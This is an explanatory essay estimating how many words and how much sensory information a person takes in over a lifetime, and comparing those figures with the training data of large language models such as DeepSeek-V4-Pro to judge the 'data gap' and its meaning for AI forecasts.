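# What the words and sensations a person takes in over a lifetime imply for how much data AI will need

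## Why compare a child's experience with an AI's training data?

Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the language a child hears with the text used to train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Michael Frank (2023) estimated that a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open model (one that anybody can download). A token is the unit of text a language model reads, and it averages about three quarters of an English word, so 33 trillion tokens is roughly 25 trillion words. That is about 400,000 times as many as a child at the top of Frank's range has heard.

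The data gap is the ratio between the data an AI model trains on and the data a person has received. Its size depends on which people and models are being compared. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares 10 to 100 million words for children with 1 to 10 trillion for many current models. It adds that two learners can encounter the same number of words but very different kinds of language.

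A large gap suggests that people have much better data efficiency (also called sample efficiency), meaning that they need much less data to reach a given level of ability. But children and models reach different levels of ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes working software and a five-year-old does not, so the difference in how much data they received can't be turned directly into an efficiency score. Frank raised a version of this concern. Researchers usually test language models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help from an adult, so some of the apparent difference may come from the tests. Frank still expected fairer tests to show a gap, because human adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models and have encountered far less language.

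### How a language model learns

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, rarer ones are split into pieces, and punctuation marks count too. Developers choose how to split the text, so the amount of text in a token varies slightly between models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that its model's training text came to about 12.5 trillion tokens, and that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes it compared, partly because the Motif 3 scheme can merge several words into one token. A difference of a fifth matters when ranking two models by their data, but it is negligible next to a ratio in the hundreds of thousands.

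The model is a very large calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Kimi (2026) presented its K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion.

A language model's parameters start with arbitrary values, so its output is gibberish. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. From the probability given to the token that actually came next, the program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. If that probability was one half, the loss at that point is one bit; if it was one in a thousand, the loss is about ten bits. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss and moves on to more text. Nobody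 labels or explains the text for the model. It learns things about grammar or geography because they help it predict.

This first and largest stage is called pretraining. DeepSeek's program adjusted the parameters some 350,000 times or more, working through up to 94.4 million tokens before each adjustment. A single adjustment could therefore draw on more language than a five-year-old has heard in a lifetime.

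Developers who have little text can train a model on it repeatedly. Each complete reading of the training data is called a pass, or "epoch". *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) describes a small model, with 124 million parameters, trained for 10 passes over 50 million words of speech to children, conversation and children's books. The model processed 500 million words in total but only 50 million words of distinct text, and it is not obvious which number to compare with a child's. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts unique data, which would give the smaller figure. According to the same page, direct comparisons work only within one domain, since the unit is an image for vision systems and a step of play for game-playing ones. A child takes in speech along with sights, sounds and touch, so does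 not fit neatly into any of these domains.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any text, but that alone doesn't make it useful. DeepSeek next trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work (tasks that take many steps and use software tools). Each specialist first learned to imitate good examples. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple rule or a test program can often score attempts in mathematics and coding. For work that is harder to check, DeepSeek had a model grade attempts against written criteria. Finally, the company trained a single model to reproduce the predictions of more than ten specialists.

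In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data. A company uses computing power to find attempts that succeed, then trains the model to predict them. Patel writes that a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The method also works only if the model has some chance of success to begin with, so companies pay human experts to supply demonstrations. Patel says this takes at least hundreds of experts for each skill.

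A single attempt at a task can also take many tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that the evaluation group METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task in one test. In that test, o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, though it is unclear how much of the allowance it used. Training on such tasks would use tokens on a similar scale, but the model produces many of them itself. Those tokens are not counted in a pretraining total like DeepSeek's 33 trillion, and the amount of human writing in the world does not limit them in the same way.

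All the learning described so far changes the model's parameters. A finished model can also learn a task from material in the prompt, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can type out the rules of an invented card game and the model can play by them. Frank considered this ability close to the center of the puzzle in 2023, because it seemed to emerge only in models with enormous training sets, while a child who has heard comparatively little language can learn a new board game at school. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) still held that in-context learning typically takes vastly more data than children receive.

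So a model's data efficiency depends on where the counting starts. A model that starts from arbitrary parameters needs trillions of tokens to become able to learn a card game, but the finished model needs only a page of instructions to learn one. Patel thinks people are still well ahead when the count starts from the finished model, because an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, while AI companies do seem to need something like that for each skill they add. Learning by reading the rules differs from acquiring a skill through training, though, and a model may be quick at the first and slow at the second.

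### Why larger models get more data

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Researchers train a range of smaller models, measure the loss of each, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to sizes nobody has tried.

The curve flattens as the amount of data grows. In the version Frank uses in the 2026 paper, each doubling of the data removes the same share of the loss that more data could still remove. Some loss always remains, because no reader could predict every next word. A developer who starts with 1 billion tokens needs 1 billion more for the first doubling and 512 billion more for the tenth, and the tenth reduces the loss less than the first.

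Children's language learning appears to follow a different sort of curve from that of language models. Frank took parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children produced between the ages of 8 and 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese, and compared their progress with that of small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The comparison used an exponent that describes how the effect of hearing language changes with experience. A value of 1 means that an hour of hearing language counts for as much at age two as at age one, and a higher value means that later hours count for more. The children's values were between 10.6 and 13.3, while the language models' clustered around 1. Because this is a statistical fit, and parents' reports partly reflect how talkative a child has become, the finding is stronger evidence of a difference in pattern than of its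 cause. It does suggest that a person's data efficiency rises with experience.

Scaling laws also explain why developers train larger models on more text. Part of the loss comes from having too few parameters and part from having too little data, and enlarging the model reduces only the first part. A developer with more computing power usually does best to increase both. Frank's 2023 figures are about half a trillion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and about a trillion for Chinchilla, from 2022; DeepSeek's 33 trillion followed in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year over the same period. The computing power needed for a training run is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If developers split a fivefold increase evenly between the two, each would slightly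 more than double every year.

### Why forecasters care

The supply of human writing does not double every year. If AI needs data in proportion to its ability, progress may run into a data bottleneck, where a lack of suitable data, rather than of computing power or ideas, limits it. Frank wrote in 2023 that there was a real risk of developers running out of high-quality text. Forecasters who expect such a bottleneck have a reason to predict later dates for very capable AI.

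If AI can learn from as little data as people do, the supply of training data hardly matters. Frank's upper estimate of the words a well-read 20-year-old has taken in is 400 million, which would fit into about 4,000 books. Some investors are betting that AI can learn this way. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) reports that the start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in seed funding to build models that learn without massive datasets.

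Another view is that the gap is real and large, but forecasters worry about it too much. Patel points out in his June essay that it would never be worth training a person who had to read all public software to become a competent programmer, because a human life is too short and the person could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model that wastefully once and spread the cost over billions of uses. This may be good enough for common office tasks, but it works less well for jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. For those jobs, Patel wrote, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work on data efficiency.

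Patel's forecast has since shortened. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons were AI's progress in subjects where a machine can check the answers, and what that progress implies for AI research. Neither reason depends on the data gap being small today.

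### Floor, ceiling or poor guide

People who compare AI with human learners in their forecasts tend to make one of three claims about how much data AI needs.

The floor is the claim that no learner can reach human ability with less data than people receive. A driving instructor uses similar reasoning when he refuses to enter anyone for the test before 20 hours of lessons because no pupil has ever been ready sooner. The rule may be sound, but it is based on past pupils, and one exceptionally quick beginner would disprove it. Likewise, a single machine that matched human ability on a tenth of the words a person takes in would disprove the floor.

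The ceiling is the claim that AI need not use more data than people receive, because people manage with that much. Similarly, if a course is said to take 200 hours but the girl next door passed after 20, the skill cannot require 200 hours of everyone. Her passing doesn't show how she did it, however, or whether another child could do the same. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens do not refute the ceiling, because it concerns what is possible, not what current methods achieve. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict when developers will find a better method.

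The words "floor" and "ceiling" cause a good deal of confusion because a floor on the data a learner needs is also a ceiling on its efficiency. If 4 litres is the least fuel any car can use to travel 100 kilometres, then 25 kilometres per litre is the most efficient any car can be. *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'* (Bellan, Korosec and colleagues, 2026), a TechCrunch podcast episode about Flapping Airplanes, treats the brain in its slogan as a minimum for AI to match and then surpass. In terms of the data AI needs, the brain then sets a ceiling, because the amount people take in should be enough and less might do.

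The remaining position is that the amount of data a person receives is a poor guide to how much AI will need or when a shortage will slow it. Horses and lorries both pull loads, but they run on different things and their owners face different costs, so a haulage firm would not predict a diesel shortage from the amount of hay a horse eats.

The ceiling reading and the poor-guide reading lead to different conclusions about learning to drive. Patel notes that a teenager can learn in about 20 hours, far less than self-driving cars have needed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the lessons follow roughly two decades of something like pretraining, in which the learner has been seeing, moving and judging distances. Patel had already answered this objection, arguing that even with some 16 years of physical experience included,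 the teenager has used at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have. Patel doesn't show how he got that figure, and it depends heavily on how much of what a teenager sees counts as data about driving.

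## How many words does a person hear and read?

Nobody has recorded all the language a person hears in a lifetime, or even in a childhood, so researchers record a sample of what a child hears, work out the number of words per hour, and multiply by the child's waking hours. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025), a study of why young English speakers leave out the subjects of sentences, gives waking hours by age, which add up to about 20,600 hours by a child's fifth birthday. At that age, every extra 100 words per hour adds about 2 million words to the total.

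Published hourly rates differ by far more than that. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews 13 studies of young children's homes, with averages ranging from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. Over 20,600 hours, those rates give totals of 20 million to 56 million words. Some of the difference is between families, but much of it comes from how the researchers made their recordings.

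### Observers and recorders in the home

The best-known counts come from the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who published them in 1995. Observers visited 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were about three, and the team transcribed more than 1,300 hours of audio. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dupoux, 2018) converts the results into words per year. Its figures imply that children in the professional families heard about 2,150 words an hour addressed to them, and children in families on public assistance about 620.

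According to Linguistic Discovery's *How much should you talk to your toddler?*, Hart and Risley multiplied their rates by 100 waking hours a week. Over five years, that gives 16 million words at the lower rate and 56 million at the higher. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same range for the study, 15 to 55 million words by age five. Both ends of the range seem to be group averages, so the quietest and most talkative homes probably fall outside it.

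The main weakness is the extrapolation from one hour a month. The observers usually came in the early evening, when families talk more than they do on average, and parents may talk more with a stranger in the room. The groups were also small, with 13 professional families and only six on public assistance.

Day-long recorders avoid some of these problems. LENA, an American research foundation, makes one that fits in the front pocket of a child's clothes. Its software sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, the child's voice, other children, television and noise, then estimates the number of adult words from the consonants and vowels it detects. Gilkerson and colleagues used it in a 2017 study of 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area, with children aged 2 to 48 months. From 3,213 12-hour recordings, they found an average of about 12,700 adult words a day. That would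 come to 23 million by age five, and Yang and colleagues give the study's range as 10 to 35 million.

The software often misidentifies who is speaking, but in 70 hours of recordings that people had also transcribed, the errors nearly cancelled out and the word count was only 2% too low. More importantly, it leaves out television and any speech that is too faint or overlaps with other speech. LENA's *Adult Words* also warns that its counts may be less accurate in languages other than English, because their sounds and word lengths differ.

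Gilkerson's average is about 1,060 words an hour, including adults talking to each other. In the 2026 study of word learning, Frank pooled hand-transcribed data from Hart and Risley and a later study and got 1,537 words an hour for speech to the child alone. Frank's figure is higher even though it leaves out talk between adults. One reason is that Gilkerson's recorder keeps running during naps, so the 1,060 is a rate per hour of the day, not per waking hour. Short visits also catch families at their most talkative. When researchers filmed 44 infants for an hour and also recorded audio of them for a whole day, the films contained two to four times as many nouns a minute.

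Recording a child almost continuously avoids the risk of sampling an untypical hour. Roy and colleagues did this in the Human Speechome Project, and their 2015 study used audio and video from one child's home. Frank cites that study, together with Dupoux's survey, for an upper figure of about a million words a month. But the study covers only one child, and a household willing to live with microphones in the ceiling is unlikely to be typical. The First 1,000 Days project has since recorded 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day.

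Some researchers count hours of speech instead of words, which suits models that learn from sound. In *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, Räsänen (2026) describes a simulation in which Lavechin and colleagues used up to 3,200 hours of speech to represent what a child hears by age three. He also cites a 2024 paper by Coffey and colleagues for estimates of infants' exposure. At Dupoux's figure of 400 milliseconds per word, or 9,000 words per hour of unbroken speech, 3,200 hours would contain about 29 million words. A child who heard a million words a month would hear 36 million by the same age.

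### Families outside North America

Most of these children were American, and children elsewhere can hear much less speech addressed to them. Tseltal Mayan children in Mexico hear about 3.6 minutes of such speech an hour, roughly a third of the figure for North American English. At 400 milliseconds a word, that is 540 words an hour, or about 11 million by age five. These children still produce their first words and first word combinations at the usual ages.

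The Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, speak even less to small children. Cristia and colleagues reported in 2019, based on spot observations of daily life, that people spent under a minute of each daylight hour talking to children younger than four. By the same conversion, that would be at most about 3 million words by age five. Observers who check only at intervals can miss brief remarks, so the true figure may be higher. In a later study, researchers recorded 24 Tsimane children for a day. The total was four times as large when they included background talk, overlapping voices and vocal sounds that weren't words as when they counted only clear, nearby speech.

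Bergelson et al. (2023) assembled a larger and more geographically varied collection, with more than 40,000 hours of audio from 1,001 children on six continents. They wanted to compare how strongly different factors predict children's language development, so they don't give a lifetime word count. *What do babies hear* (Casillas et al., 2017) used one day-long recording from each of 61 children under two. The recordings came from four laboratories and could be combined because the laboratories shared a system of annotation.

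Software errors can be especially misleading when researchers compare cultures or family types. If a program often mistakes an older sister for the mother, homes with more children will appear to contain more adult speech. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) proposes a statistical correction that estimates how much women, men, the child and other children really spoke, allowing the amounts to vary with the number of siblings. Even with better software, researchers would still have to decide which speech to count.

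### Which words count

Children overhear a lot of talk meant for other people. Bunce and colleagues (2024), whose abstract appears in LENA's *Research Database*, studied 69 children in five language groups and found that in every group children heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. Dupoux's survey includes a Dutch infant who had about 9.3 million words a year within earshot, almost seven times the 1.4 million addressed to the infant. In the well-off American families that another team in the survey visited, counting all audible speech instead of only speech addressed to the child raises the total by about two thirds, from 11 million words a year to 18 million.

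Overheard speech may do little for a small child's vocabulary. A study of 29 Spanish-speaking toddlers in low-income American families found that those who heard more speech addressed to them knew more words, while the amount they overheard made no detectable difference. But experiments have shown that children can learn words from conversations they take no part in.

All audible speech is the fairer comparison with a language model's training data, because the model's total includes all the text it was trained on, whether or not it learned anything from it. The smaller count, of speech addressed to the child, is also useful for estimating how little language a child can manage with, since children who are seldom spoken to still learn to talk.

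The same choices explain much of the dispute over the "word gap", Hart and Risley's claim that by age four children in professional families have heard 30 million more words than children in families on public assistance. In their data, the two groups differ by about 1,540 words heard per hour. Over four years, that adds up to 32 million words if children are awake 100 hours a week, but 20 million with the nine-hour day that Dupoux uses for the same families. Gilkerson and colleagues put the gap between children of the most and least educated mothers at 4 million words. They found a gap of 30 million only between the most talkative 2% of families and the quietest 2%.

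Sperry and colleagues revisited the question in 2019, counting speech from everyone around the child and not only the main caregiver. This raised the totals a good deal in some poor communities. Critics replied that the study had no group like Hart and Risley's professionals, and that overhearing other people talk is a poor substitute for being spoken to. The disagreement matters less for a lifetime total than it might seem to, because both sides accept that some children hear several times as many words as others. They disagree mainly about how well social class predicts which children those are.

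Television can matter more than any of this. Broadcast speech runs at about 8,600 words an hour, so one hour a day adds 3.1 million words a year. With two hours a day, a child would hear nearly as many words from television as from people, taking Frank's average rate for the words from people. Gilkerson's recordings contain television speech, but the word counts exclude it, and Frank's 2023 figures cover only language from people around the child. None of the counts so far includes signing, so they don't apply to a deaf child who learns a sign language.

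All these totals also count every repetition of a word. If a father reads the same 500-word picture book every night for a month, his daughter hears 15,000 words but only 500 words of distinct text. An AI developer would call that 30 passes over a very small dataset. Ordinary speech is repetitive too, and Frank notes that a toddler may have heard a word like "book" thousands of times before saying it. Nobody seems to have worked out how much smaller a child's total would be if repeated sentences counted only once.

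### Frank's upper and lower bounds

Frank (2023) calculates the range for a five-year-old by multiplying 60 months by 100,000 words a month at the low end and 1 million at the high end, which gives 6 million to 60 million words. At the same rates, the range by age 20 is 24 million to 240 million, which Frank rounds to 30 million and 200 million. Reading raises the upper figure to 400 million.

The range is wider than Hart and Risley's 15 to 55 million or Gilkerson's 10 to 35 million, but some families still fall outside it. Frank calls the upper bound "soft", and the 2026 figures suggest that many children exceed it. At 1,537 words an hour and 12 waking hours a day, a child would hear about 561,000 words a month and 34 million by age five. Roughly two thirds of children would hear between 20 and 58 million by that age. If the rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as this spread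 implies, about one child in seven would hear more than a million words a month, and fewer than one in a thousand would hear under 100,000.

The lower bound therefore looks safer than the upper one, at least for American children. But it comes from a study of North American babies, and the Tsimane figures suggest that some children elsewhere have fewer words than that addressed to them. They may well hear more than the lower bound if all nearby talk is counted.

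Individual recordings produce more extreme numbers. In Dupoux's survey, the quietest family would reach only about 38,000 words a month and the most talkative more than 2 million. In another group, of two- to four-year-olds, the daily count ranged from 3,177 adult words in one family to 45,478 in another. I would not base a lifetime total on any of these numbers, because a few hours or days of recording will make families look more different than they would over several years. Families have quiet days and noisy ones. In Gilkerson's study, word counts from recordings a month apart had a correlation of only 0.44, where 1 would mean that families kept exactly the same relative positions.

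The choice of waking hours has a similar effect. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), a mathematical study of vocabulary learning, calculates that a person hears 142 million words by age 18 at 1,800 words an hour for 12 attentive hours a day, but 32 million at 600 words an hour for eight attentive hours. Both cases are plausible, and the larger total is more than four times the smaller.

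### What reading adds

People take in words much faster by reading than by listening. An adult reads silently at about 238 words a minute, or 14,000 an hour, so an hour of reading supplies as many words as nine waking hours of speech at Frank's average rate.

Frank's heavy reader finishes two or three 100,000-word books a week, or 10 to 16 million words a year. Over 10 to 15 years, that adds about 160 million words to the 240 million from speech. Reading this much takes two to three hours a day at the adult reading speed. Some people read that much, and Frank allows that a constant reader could exceed 400 million words.

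Young children can't, however, because they read too slowly. At the end of first grade, an American child reads about 53 words a minute aloud, and at that speed two long books a week would take nine hours a day. A more typical child who reads for 20 minutes a day at 120 words a minute takes in under a million words a year, compared with nearly 7 million from speech. So reading adds little to a 12-year-old's total unless the child is exceptional. An adult who reads for an hour a day, including messages and work, takes in about 5 million words a year from reading, which is close to the amount from speech.

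### From childhood to old age

There is much less evidence after early childhood. Gilkerson and colleagues left out recordings of children older than 48 months because nobody had validated the software beyond that age. Within the early years, the rate seems steady. Frank checked four sets of recordings of children between 8 and 36 months and found no significant change with age, and Gilkerson's counts were flat after about five months. But school, work and living alone could change how much speech a person hears, so any total for a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old depends on the assumption that these changes roughly balance out. A rough check is possible for 12-year-olds, because Yang and colleagues use 100 million words to represent early adolescence, which is not far from the middle estimate in the table below.

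Online discussions of AI sometimes give a much larger lifetime figure, 10 billion words. It is based on about five words a second for 64 years, with no breaks for sleep or silence. A person who heard a million words a month, read three long books a week from age ten and watched four hours of television a day would reach about 2.7 billion words by age 70.

The table takes its low and high speech rates from Frank's 2023 bounds and its middle rate from the 2026 average. The reading habits are illustrative. Television has its own row because it is easy to count twice or forget.

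| Estimate | Age 5 | Age 12 | Age 20 | Age 70 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 million | 14 million | 24 million | 84 million | 100,000 words heard a month throughout life; no reading |
| Middle | 34 million | 85 million | 180 million | 780 million | 561,000 words heard a month throughout life; 20 minutes of reading a day from age 7 to 12 at 120 words a minute, then an hour a day at 238 |
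| High | 60 million | 175 million | 400 million | 1.8 billion | 1 million words heard a month throughout life; three 100,000-word books a week from age 10 |
| Extra for each daily hour of television | 9 million | 31 million | 56 million | 210 million | 8,580 words an hour, starting at age 2 |

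## How much information reaches the senses, and how much of it matters?

Word counts leave out almost everything a child sees, hears and touches. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that children are not short of data once vision is included. If he is right, the data gap between children and AI models exists only because researchers have been counting words, and AI developers should train on video.

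### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun gave a well-known version of the argument in March 2024, recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He started with the text used to train a large language model, about 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, that is 20 terabytes, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun put the flow through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second, which gives a total of 1,150 terabytes, and he rounded this to 1,000. By this estimate, the child has seen 50 times as much data as the model's training text contains.

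In *Model Distillation*, the data scientist Tho Le (2025) repeats the calculation behind the figure of 20 megabytes a second. Each of the two eyes has a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries 10 bytes a second.

LeCun has also used a much lower rate. In *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he says the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to 58 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. He used the same total in Paris after leaving Meta to found AMI, which trains models on video, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His rounded totals for the child differ by a factor of ten, and the rates behind them by a factor of twenty.

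His figure for text, by contrast, rose from 20 terabytes to 100. The time needed to read it rose only from 170,000 years to 400,000, so part of the increase in terabytes seems to come from counting more bytes per token. Together, the two changes eliminate the child's advantage, which had been 50 times as much data.

Both rates for the optic nerve are defensible, because the higher one is close to the nerves' capacity and the lower one is close to what they usually carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that very strong stimuli can make each fibre fire 50 times a second, with about two bits in each signal. That comes to 12.5 megabytes a second for one eye and 25 for both, not far from LeCun's 20. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) cites the vision scientist David Marr for a rate of 10 million bits a second,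 or 1.25 megabytes, based on 10 signals a second from each fibre in natural viewing. The lower rate suits a lifetime total better, since children spend most of their time looking at ordinary things. Counting the second eye would add little new information, because both eyes see nearly the same scene.

### Two other estimates

The AI engineer James Betker made a similar argument in *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023). He calculated how much a three-year-old would have to take in to match Llama 65B, a Meta language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits a token, Llama's text comes to 22.4 trillion bits. Three years of 12-hour days contain 47.3 million seconds, so the child would need 474,000 bits a second. Betker estimated that the eyes could supply 26 billion bits a second, multiplying 576 million pixels by 23 bits of colour and by two eyes. His figures for the other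 senses were 4 million bits a second for touch, 160,000 for hearing, 400 for smell and 5 for taste.

The figure for sight is far too high. An eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, but only a million fibres leading out of it. But Betker accepted that the brain uses a small fraction of what it receives, and his argument holds if that fraction is as low as one part in 55,000. Even Marr's figure of 10 million bits a second for one eye was about 20 times what Betker needed. Models have since grown, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would raise the requirement to 11 million bits a second, slightly more than Marr's figure.

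Patel's total is much smaller. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that the senses take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood, but he doesn't show the calculation. Over 18 years of 12-hour days, 100 billion tokens would be about 350 a second. At 16 bits each, that is 5,600 bits a second. Marr's figure for one eye is nearly 2,000 times as high, so Patel must be assuming that the signal from the eyes can be compressed enormously before it is counted. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are still 330 times as many as 100 billion.

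### Why raw bits mislead

Ordinary video can be compressed about that much. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) starts with a single high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 50 million bits at 24 bits a pixel. Standard compression software reduces it to about 267,000 bits, and most viewers notice no difference. This works largely because each frame is nearly the same as the one before, so the software mostly stores the changes. The paper then divides by a further ten, to about 25,000 bits, to allow for details that people can't perceive. The total reduction is about 2,000-fold, though the last step is a rough judgement.

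A child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 60 megabytes at LeCun's lower rate, and hardly any of what arrives after the first second is new.

Text can also be compressed, but much less than video. English carries only about one bit per letter, because a reader can guess many letters from those that came before. A token is about three quarters of a five-letter word, so it would carry roughly 4 bits instead of 16. Compression therefore removes about three quarters of the data in text and more than 99% of the data in video. The signal in the optic nerve is less redundant than raw video, since circuits in the retina have already reduced it at least tenfold. But comparing byte counts probably still overstates how much information vision provides relative to text.

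LeCun regards the redundancy as an advantage. In the version that Le quotes, he says it is exactly what self-supervised learning needs, in which a system hides part of its data and learns to predict it from the rest, as a language model does with the next token. If successive moments had nothing in common, the system could not learn to predict one from another. Betker also thinks redundancy helps a learner find out what matters, and he points out that people on the internet repeat themselves endlessly too.

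Repetition may be useful, but if so, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a child can learn from them. Television static is almost impossible to compress, so 16,000 hours of it would have an enormous byte count even after compression, but a child would learn nothing from watching it.

Some of what the eye receives is as unpredictable as static. A child can learn that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but nobody can predict where each drop will go. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a training method that predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of its pixels. The summary leaves out whatever the system can't predict. When LeCun compares a child with a language model, he counts all the detail, including much that his own method is designed to discard.

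In 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman put a related objection to LeCun, that language is already very compressed and may contain more knowledge per byte than vision does. A parent can warn a child about a hot stove in a few words, and many hours of looking at stoves might not teach the same thing. LeCun replied that people handle physical tasks, such as building something out of wood, with mental models that have little to do with language. Infants' knowledge of gravity is a good example for his case. Most six-month-olds don't yet know that unsupported objects fall, while ten-month-olds do, and nobody could have explained it to them in words. This shows that infants learn important things without language, but not that they need terabytes of data to do it.

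### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits a second for the 6 million cones in one eye. People seem to use only a small fraction of this information, since their behaviour appears to run at about 10 bits a second.

The first example in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second. At one bit per letter, that is 10 bits a second. In the paper, this rate includes only differences that change the outcome of the task, so hitting a different key counts, but blinking or hitting the same key harder does not.

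Slow fingers are an obvious explanation, so the researchers also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied it for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. As Meister says in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, information seems to enter the brain through perception at about the same rate as it leaves through movement.

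Some other estimates are higher. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Vision* (2025) gives about 40 for visual recognition, and *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* allows a few hundred for what people can consciously report. All of these are tiny compared with the flow through the optic nerve.

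The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 waking hours. For comparison, the text used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes to 66 terabytes at two bytes a token.

| What is counted | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones in both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | 23,000 terabytes |
| Uncompressed high-definition video | 1.5 billion | 11,000 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's higher rate | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes |
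| One optic nerve in natural viewing (Marr) | 10 million | 72 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's lower rate; also compressed video | 8 million | 58 terabytes |
| Video at 25,000 bits a frame | 750,000 | 5 terabytes |
| Visual recognition (*Vision*) | 40 | 290 megabytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes |

Language looks much more important at the bottom of the table than at the top. By the middle estimate, a four-year-old has heard about 27 million words. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, that is 17 megabytes, or nearly a quarter of the 72 megabytes. This is a rough guide, because the one-bit figure assumes a listener who already knows English well.

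Not everyone accepts that 10 bits a second describes everything a person does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in the New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including those would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. The calculation assumes 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, measured 10 times a second. But joints move smoothly and together, so most of those bits are predictable, as they are in video.

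A more serious objection for a comparison with AI is that the brain might learn from images a person never consciously notices. Zheng and Meister respond by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines only within about 20 degrees of vertical, and their brains partly rewired to match. Narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only about two bits. Other general properties of scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take few bits to describe, and a brain can apply the same adjustment across the whole field of view.

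This is a good answer for general properties, but a child also learns particular faces, rooms and animals by looking, and the evidence from kittens doesn't show how many bits those take. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people must remember to perform as they do on memory tests. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that his estimates came to around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Like Zheng and Meister's work, this suggests that people keep very little of what they see.

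However, a learner may need to see much more data than it keeps. A gold panner may wash a tonne of gravel to get a gram of gold, but a gram of gravel would not have been enough. The 72 megabytes is therefore no better than the 58 terabytes as an estimate of a child's training data. The amount a child needs could be anywhere between the two.

### What a speaker stores

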